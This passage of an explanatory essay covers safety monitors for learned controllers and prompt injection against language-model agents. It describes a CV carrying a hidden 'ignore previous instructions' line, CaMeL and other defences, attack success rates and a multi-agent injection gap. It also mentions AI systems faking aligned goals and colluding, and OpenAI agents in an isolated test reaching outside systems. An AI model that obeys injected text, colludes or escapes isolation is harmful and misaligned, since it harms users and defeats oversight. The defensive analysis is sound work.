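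The sensors must also be trustworthy. The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software pushed the nose down because it acted on one false reading, and a verified monitor with the same input could make a similar mistake. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) considers deliberate interference in mobile networks, where the monitor relies partly on reports from customers' phones. An attacker can create an unusual load on the network and report it truthfully, so authenticating the report does not help. Extra sensors help only if the uncompromised ones provide enough information to determine whether the system is within its safe limit. Even without an attacker, delays and measurement errors reduce the switching margin, as they did for the car.

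Finally, the learned controller must not be able to bypass the monitor. A second connection to the brakes or steering would be an obvious bypass. Wan and colleagues describe a less obvious one, a rule that skips the check when the planner reports high confidence. Under that rule, the monitor would never check a planner that always reports high confidence.

### Aviation guidance in 2026

Aviation regulators are moving towards this arrangement but have not settled on one way to certify learned components. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (*GURU*, November 2026) reviewed guidance papers and roadmaps from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the FAA, along with research on runtime assurance. They found agreement on placing a learned component behind an independently designed monitor, with hard limits and a person able to intervene. A joint process standard from the industry standards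 bodies SAE International and EUROCAE was still in development.

Grosvenor and colleagues work for a company that builds such systems, and they claim in their abstract that aviation guidance "now requires this pattern". This claim is stronger than their evidence supports, because the evidence consists largely of concept papers, roadmaps and an unfinished standard. They also write that these sources do not form a single certification regime.

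In 2023, Cofer suggested two places to start. One was software whose failure would have only minor effects, because existing rules set few requirements for how such software works inside. The other was small networks with a few numerical inputs, which engineers might be able to analyse thoroughly enough even for critical functions. Analysis of one such network, a collision-avoidance network from Boeing, revealed a defect in which the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Networks that interpret camera images are among the most useful, but they were still too large to analyse this way.

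*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same protection for much larger models. Language and vision models would interpret scenes and help with planning in vehicles and drones, but would not control the machine directly. During operation, a Simplex monitor would supervise the learned controller and could hand over to a verified one. In air traffic management, people still have that supervisory role. The FAA introduced an AI-based airspace management system in September 2026, but air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, as Grosvenor and colleagues note.

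## Language models that cannot separate instructions from data

A language model receives its instructions and the data it works on as one stream of text, and nothing inside the model reliably separates them. Anyone who can add text to that stream, for example by sending an email that the model will summarise, can therefore try to give it instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Nobody knows how to build a language model without this defect, so developers limit what the model can do, train it to resist injected instructions, or both. A verified monitor like those in the last section is of limited use because no instrument can measure whether text is harmful.

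### Hidden text in a job application

Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs. For each CV, the recruiter's software combines the text with an instruction to score whether the CV meets the requirements, and sends both to the model in one prompt. One candidate has added a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The line is hidden from the recruiter, but the model may act on it. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published in December 2025.

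The attack resembles SQL injection, which has troubled websites for nearly 30 years. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. If a program pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, the visitor can type a command of their own and perhaps copy or change the whole database. Parameterised queries fix this completely. The program sends the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, and the database treats that text as data even if it contains a command.

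That fix works because a database already handles commands and data differently. A language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and it processes the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV in the same way. Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to give the instruction priority. Both methods make an injection less likely to succeed, but David C points out that they add a distinction that the technology itself lacks. He concludes that developers may never be able to fully remove prompt injection. His argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof, so it does not rule out a different kind of model that lacks the defect.

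### Limits outside the model

A "confused deputy" is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Engineers can usually repair such a program. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed. If the model can use tools, such as programs that send emails or make payments, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

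He therefore wants the main protection to come from ordinary software outside the model, which applies fixed rules whatever text the model has read. One simple rule is that a model handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant that reads emails from strangers would then have access only to tools that its owner would trust a stranger to use.

He has little faith in filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The trackers in memory chips had the same weakness, since they caught only the patterns their designers expected. Logs are more useful because attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls can give an early warning.

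David C writes that a system may not be a good use for a language model if it cannot tolerate the risk that remains. In the military order of precedence, declining such a use counts as eliminating the hazard. Declining is also much easier before anyone depends on the system. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

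### CaMeL on an email task

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, a system that puts the limits outside the model. The programmer Simon Willison explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In one of the examples he discusses, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes, which may also contain an injection. CaMeL divides the work among three parts:

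1. The planner is a language model that sees the user's request but never the notes. It writes a short program: find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, and send it.
2. The reader is a second language model, which extracts the name and the address from the notes. It cannot use any tools.
3. The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program. It records where each value came from, and checks the rules before it carries out a step.

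An injection in the notes cannot add a step, such as forwarding the user's other emails, because the planner never receives it. But it can make the reader return a stranger's address in place of Bob's. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the notes. A rule can then allow emails to addresses the user already trusts and require the user's approval for any others. Willison's earlier design, the Dual LLM pattern of 2023, had a planner and a reader but no such rules, so it would have sent the document to the stranger.

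The injection could also change the document's name. CaMeL can label each document with the people allowed to read it, so a rule can stop the assistant from sending Bob a confidential file. But if Bob is allowed to read both documents, no permission rule will stop the assistant from sending him the wrong one.

Willison likes CaMeL because its enforcement does not rely on more AI. He argues that a trained filter that catches 99 percent of attacks is inadequate because attackers will look for the other 1 percent. But he worries about leaving users to write and maintain CaMeL's rules. Strict rules also produce frequent requests for approval, and people who see too many start to approve them without reading, much as Tesla drivers got used to the first stage of a warning.

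### Tasks completed with and without CaMeL

Most tests of CaMeL use the AgentDojo benchmark (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). AgentDojo gives agents, which are language models that use tools, ordinary tasks and measures how often malicious instructions in the data divert them.

CaMeL stops nearly all of these attacks, but agents using it complete fewer tasks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2 percent of ordinary tasks with no defence and apparently 28.1 percent with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks.

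*MetaPermit* (2026) found that tasks often failed because the planner wrote a valid program that did not finish the job. An agent that stops halfway does not carry out the attacker's instruction either, so much of CaMeL's protection in this test came from runs that were useless to the user. All the runs used one model, MiniMax-M2.7, and a model that writes better programs might do better.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They describe CaMeL's performance penalty in earlier AgentDojo tests as "comparatively modest", and expect it to fall as models improve at planning and writing code. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed, so results depend on the rules as well as the model. The designers of competing systems ran several of the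 less favourable tests, and they had little reason to tune CaMeL as carefully as their own systems.

None of the 629 attacks tested succeeded. By the 3/*T* rule, this would put the success rate below about 0.5 percent if future attacks resembled those tested, but attackers will look for different ones, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. CaMeL's design is a stronger argument for it, because text that never reaches the planner cannot change the plan.

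Some tasks are hard to plan without seeing the data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner cannot see the screen, so its plans have to cover whatever might appear there. They contained about 40 branches on average, compared with 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The isolated agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models that ran without isolation.

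### What CaMeL does not protect

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers no protection if someone persuades the user to paste in a malicious request. CaMeL also does not inspect the final output, so a summary could repeat an instruction hidden in the document, and the person reading the summary might follow it.

An agent that follows a fixed plan can still act on false information. Foerster and colleagues note that if the reader misreports what is on the screen, the agent may take the wrong branch of a sound plan. Rules can catch some false values in an email task, because sending a message to a given address has a clear meaning. It is much harder to write rules for mouse clicks, because the meaning of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

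The protection can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. One agent may correctly treat a piece of text as untrusted, then include it in a request to a second agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a successful attack on this gap. In their broader tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent used it separately, and 0.0 percent when the agents passed instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. The separate channels reduced the number of tasks completed, though less for the strongest models.

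The interpreter can also have faults. Garby and colleagues describe cases in which it loses track of where information came from, and note that CaMeL's tracking has not been proved sound. They built an agent whose tracking has a machine-checked proof of soundness, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on banking tasks.

### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one example of a broader strategy. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues describe six patterns based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. To achieve this, each pattern makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

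| Pattern | Restriction | What an injection can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the retrieved data |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any data | The content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for that document |
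| Dual LLM | The planner never sees the data, and the reader has no tools | The values that the reader returns |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The action chosen from the request |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models. They recommend building agents for particular jobs instead. For example, a customer service chatbot that can only look up an order or open the password page is not very versatile, but it is enough for many shops.

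### Training models to resist

The companies that make language models also work on the component itself, by training it to ignore instructions that arrive in the data. Their results improved considerably in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), compares models on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan:

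| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

In a separate test of agents that browse the web, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Against the previous model, Opus 4.8, 31.5 percent of browser attempts succeeded without additional safeguards and 0.5 percent with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. OpenAI calls its newer GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

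These are the companies' own claims, and the companies don't all measure the same thing. Determined attackers have defeated many published defences, and Foerster and colleagues say that defences that rely on recognising an attack are fragile.

Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed, as they did for the planner that could try the monitors repeatedly. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeds 0.2 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3 percent, slightly above the observed 2.0 percent. VentureBeat reports that when an older model, Opus 4.6, operated a computer screen, the success rate rose from 17.8 percent on the first attempt to 78.6 percent by the 200th without safeguards, or 57.1 percent with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so a good result in one setting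 is little evidence of a good result in another.

An attacker can also send the same text to many people. If an email worked 0.2 percent of the time and reached a million assistants, it would take over about 2,000 of them. Training has made attacks succeed less often, but a designer still has to decide what happens to those 2,000 users. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* concludes that protecting OpenAI's models against injections hidden in data still depends on permissions and other controls around the model.

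The two approaches work well together because CaMeL's reader is an ordinary language model that an injection can mislead. A more resistant reader would return fewer false addresses for the interpreter to catch.

### Whether training methods fail together

Developers can also combine several training methods in the hope that one will work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines this idea for seven alignment techniques, which are meant to make AI systems behave as people intend. The paper addresses catastrophic harm from very capable systems rather than prompt injection, but in either case an extra layer adds little if it fails when the others do.

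Dung and Mai use "failure mode" to mean a condition in which a technique might fail. They considered seven:

- Developers are unwilling to bear the cost of the technique.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Systems start pretending to share human goals early in training.
- Systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas.
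- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.
- Behaviour learned in training carries over dangerously to new situations.

Their table gives these totals:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that apply | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's outputs, and training favours the better ones | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | A model rates the outputs using written principles | 6 | 0 |
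| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Engineers alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits up tasks for weaker models, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 | 0 |

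All five conditions that threaten human feedback also threaten AI feedback and weak-to-strong training. These three techniques are among the easiest to adopt, so a developer might well combine them and gain little protection under those conditions. Every technique except Scientist AI depends on training carrying over safely to new situations.

Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering because at least one of the two should work under nearly every condition. That is a reason to study the pair, but the pair doesn't provide redundancy in every case. If the debating models collude, for example, only representation engineering is left, so the combination is no more reliable than that technique alone.

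The comparison rests on judgement, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. In their discussion, they are less favourable to the last two techniques than the totals suggest, writing that extreme capabilities are a problem for Scientist AI and that iterated amplification may be prone to both deception and collusion. The totals also treat every condition as equally likely and equally serious. Two techniques that share a condition may still fail in different cases, and only experiments like those on correlated errors among language models could measure how often they fail together. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and other safeguards around the model, so their comparison does not cover designs like CaMeL.

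### Limited losses and wrong answers

Permissions can limit some kinds of harm. Suppose an assistant pays a small firm's invoices, and the payment software lets it send at most £500 a day, and only to existing suppliers. If the owner checks the account every week, the assistant can misdirect at most £3,500 before someone notices. Like the steel box around the 787 battery, this limit works without anyone knowing how often injections succeed or what they look like. It holds only if the software enforcing it works, and such controls can fail, as they did in July 2026 when OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated test reached outside systems.

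Limiting a model's permissions does not limit the harm from a wrong answer. The recruiter's model needs permission only to return a score, and it can return a false one without breaking any rule. The same is true when an injection changes the wording of an email the user asked for or gets an irrelevant file labelled as an invoice, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. Language models also give wrong answers when nobody is attacking them. The harm depends on what people do with the answer. If the firm's owner signs a £200,000 contract because of a false summary of a supplier's accounts, the £500 payment limit makes no difference.

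Someone therefore has to check the answers that matter. This is practical when checking is much quicker than doing the work, as when a bookkeeper compares a payment with the invoice. If checking takes as long as the task, the model saves no time, and users will be tempted to skip the check. Checking also catches only some errors. A recruiter who reads the ten CVs with the highest scores will probably notice an unqualified candidate among them, but will miss a good candidate whom the model scored too low.
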